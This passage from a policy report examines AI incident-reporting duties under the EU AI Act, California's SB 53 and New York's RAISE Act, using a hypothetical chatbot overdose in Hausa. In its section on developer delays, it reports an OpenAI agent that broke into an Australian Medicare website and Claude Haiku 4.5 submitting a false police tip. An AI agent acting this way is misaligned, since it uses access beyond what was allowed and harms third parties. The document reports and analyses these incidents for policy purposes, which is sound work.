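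The answer depends largely on what the company says the chatbot is for:

- **General health information** is not a high-risk use. The company would have no duty under the Act to report the overdose, even after 2028.
- **Advice on treating a particular patient** can make the software a medical device. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to devices, physical injuries will still go through that older system, and the AI Act will add reports only for breaches of fundamental rights.
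- **Sorting emergency patients by urgency** is a stand-alone high-risk use, with reporting from December 2027.

A company that wants to avoid the cost of regulation therefore has a reason to describe its chatbot as a source of general information. An authority could reject that description if the chatbot routinely recommends doses for individual children, but it would first have to find out that the chatbot does this.

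A product can also fall outside the high-risk rules because of when it was released. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market when those rules start to apply. These systems generally come under the rules only if their makers later change the design significantly.

#### What the original developer owes

The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator,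 "without undue delay". Developers of open-weight models are not exempt. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. A first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Developers that sign also agree to look for incidents in news reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and downstream companies to report them.

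None of this would help with the Berlin overdose. The original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, so its developer has no duty to report serious incidents unless the Commission designates the model. If the company had built the chatbot on a model above the threshold through an API, that model's developer would have had to report the overdose once it knew about it. But the developer would still have depended on the parent, the clinic or the company to say what had happened.

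The Act also requires model developers to inform companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits. The developer of a free, open-weight model without systemic risk may be exempt. The Berlin company could therefore be required to make its chatbot safe without having a right to the documents that would help it do so. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply with the duties that do apply.

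### When a fine-tuner becomes the model's provider

Fine-tuning changes a model, so the Berlin company might seem to have created a new one, with all the duties of a model provider. In July 2025, guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set a test to decide when this happens. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original:

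modification compute > original training compute / 3

For the Berlin company, the threshold is one third of 3 × 10²⁴, or 10²⁴ operations. A local fine-tune that uses 10²⁰ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that.

A common rule of thumb shows how much text this involves:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 33 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 500 million tokens takes about 10²⁰. The company would have to train it on five trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more text than exists in Hausa.

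According to Freshfields, if a company does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Berlin company would still be more than 300 times below the lower threshold.

The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. A company that does reach it with a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

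The test measures how much computing a company used, which is a poor indicator of how the model's safety changed. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to undo most of a model's refusals. A test of the model's behaviour would catch such changes, but every local group would have to run safety evaluations in its own language before it knew which rules applied. The compute test spares small groups this work but misses most fine-tunes that weaken refusals.

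Even if the Berlin company stays below the line, it still has duties as the provider of the chatbot, although somebody else is the provider of the model. If the chatbot is high-risk, the company will have to report serious incidents however little fine-tuning it did.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is 33 times the number of operations needed to train the original model in the Berlin case.

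Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what counts as a reportable incident, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury and harm from a "catastrophic risk". An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries towards the 50, but the harm must arise in one of the listed ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack largely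 by itself. One child's overdose is far too small to qualify. Even 60 overdoses from the same bad advice would probably not count, because a wrong dose is not one of the listed causes.

The law lets members of the public report incidents directly, so the parent could reach the state without the company's help. But the office must review developers' reports, and only "may" review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without names, which could reveal patterns but probably not which product to avoid.

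New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law now follows California's closely. The main difference for reporting is speed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version keeps a 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the penalties for large developers as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people cannot sue under the law.

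JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the New York law does not regulate deployers as a group. If another company has changed a model, the developer may describe the limits of its own knowledge when it reports an incident, according to a memo from the governor quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That is fair to a developer that cannot see what a fine-tuner did, but the state could receive a report that explains very little, and the fine-tuner has no matching duty to supply the rest.

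### How long two large developers took

Two incidents in 2026 show how slowly reports can travel even when a company has security staff, complete records and no intermediary. Both involved AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and happened during the developers' own testing or internal use.

**OpenAI and the Medicare portal.** In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

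| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
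| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which may explain the first 54 days of the delay. The next 29 days are harder to justify, because OpenAI had already documented the breach. Its email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

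The Australian prime minister said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have responded better (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

**Anthropic and the false police tip.** On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators.

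Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. That may help explain why neither company treated its incident as urgent, but the people running the affected websites had no chance to judge for themselves.

California's 15-day deadline probably did not apply to either incident, since neither caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. If it had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed it by at least two weeks. The 54 days before that would not necessarily have counted, because the deadline runs from discovery. A company with poor records may discover an incident much later, or never, without missing the deadline.

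The two cases suggest that a duty to report depends on someone looking for incidents and someone reading the reports. The Berlin company may have no security team to find the bad answer and no contact at the authority who can read Hausa. Two cases are too few to show how long developers usually take, and a review of old test runs is different from a complaint by an injured user.

### Harms that reach no database

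If the company also offered its chatbot in Kano, in northern Nigeria, an identical overdose there would fall outside even the future EU rules for high-risk systems, which require reports to the authority in the EU country where the harm occurred. Any duty to report the overdose would have to come from Nigerian law.

Public incident databases could fill some of the gap, since they record harms whether or not a law requires a report. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707 and links it to five reports. The OECD's incident monitor also draws on the news. Because such databases depend heavily on published accounts of harm, they may miss an overdose that a family in Kano discusses with a local nurse, whereas a break-in at an Australian government website attracts national and international coverage in English.

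These databases therefore probably miss more incidents in poorer countries and in languages other than English, but counting their entries would not show how many more. A low count for Nigeria could also mean that fewer people there use AI, or that fewer of them are harmed. A better check would be to search Hausa news and clinic records for AI incidents and see how many the databases contain, then do the same in English for comparison.

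Database entries can also name the wrong company's model, as the OECD's entry on Kumma did. Official reports could eventually provide better records than news coverage. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) is meant to match the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible, to make incidents easier to compare across countries. But if only high-risk systems and the largest models have to report, harms from small local chatbots will still be missing from the official records.

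### Who should be responsible?

People disagree about whether the law should place the main burden on the company closest to the user, the model's developer, or both.

#### The company closest to the user

The clinic and the chatbot company chose to give health advice in Hausa. They know who the patients are, and they could have asked a Hausa-speaking nurse to check the doses. The original developer cannot anticipate every use of its model, so it seems reasonable to regulate the finished product.

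A safety requirement that applies only to the company adapting an AI product also changes what the product's developer does. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, describes a mathematical model that its author built with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. In the model, the developer and the adapting company each decide how much to invest in safety and performance. If the requirement is weak, the product can end up less safe than it would be with no requirement.

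Suppose that, without regulation, the developer brings a product to a safety level of 6 and the app maker adds 4, for a total of 10. A new law then requires app makers to bring their products to at least 9. The developer knows that the app maker must reach 9 whatever level it starts from, so it saves money by stopping at 3. The app maker adds 6 to comply. It now does more work than before, but the product's safety level has fallen from 10 to 9.

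The article presents this as a possible effect, not a measurement of any existing law. The effect may be weaker for open-weight models, because their developers often do not know who uses them and have less reason to plan around a particular customer. The practical objection is stronger in the Berlin case, because the company cannot easily find weaknesses it inherited from the original model and may not have the money to look.

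#### The developer

A developer has more money and more safety staff than almost any company that builds on its model, and one fix to the model can protect the users of thousands of products. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress argued in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* that developers should enforce their usage policies on API customers, require content moderation and let users and deployers report problems. It wanted deployers to be accountable too, but it asked developers to act immediately because the requirements they placed on other companies were "almost nonexistent". Developers have since tightened some of their rules, and OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy shows that they can enforce their rules.

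The developer has that power only when it runs the model. It cannot monitor or repair a copy on someone else's server in Berlin. If the law made it pay for the overdose anyway, its safest response would be to stop releasing weights, and groups working in Hausa or Javanese would lose the models they build on. The objection is weaker for an API, where the developer has much more control. But a developer facing heavy penalties might accept only customers with their own lawyers and reviewers, which would shut out many small companies.

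#### Both

The same mathematical model offers some support for sharing the duty. When well-chosen requirements applied to both companies, each could invest in safety knowing that the other had to contribute. In some cases, the product became safer and performed better, and both companies earned more. The EU's law comes closest to this arrangement because it has separate duties for models and for finished systems, though neither set covers the Berlin case.

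Shared responsibility can also leave nobody clearly at fault. Neumann and Singh compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup. When the soup tastes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which ingredient is responsible, and the fault may lie in the combination. The developer could show that its model gave safe doses in English, and the Berlin company could show that its fine-tuning data contained no errors. Neumann and Singh want audits to examine the whole chain, which would require companies to open their records to the same auditor.

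Every version of the duty burdens small companies proportionally more. If keeping records, training staff and preparing reports takes 200 hours a year, that is about 6% of working time for a company with two full-time employees, but a negligible share for a large developer. The Commission's high threshold for fine-tuners avoids much of this burden, but only by leaving most of them without the duties of a model provider.

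A lighter duty might be enough for the smallest companies. They could keep each conversation for a set period, with a record of which model version produced it, and pass any report of serious harm to the developer and a public authority, which would both investigate. The AI Act will require something close to this from deployers of high-risk systems, and the duty could extend to all health chatbots without requiring a two-person company to find the cause of an overdose. Storing health conversations would create a privacy risk, so the period would have to be short. The parent would also need to know where to complain, which the company could explain in a sentence of Hausa on the chatbot's first screen.
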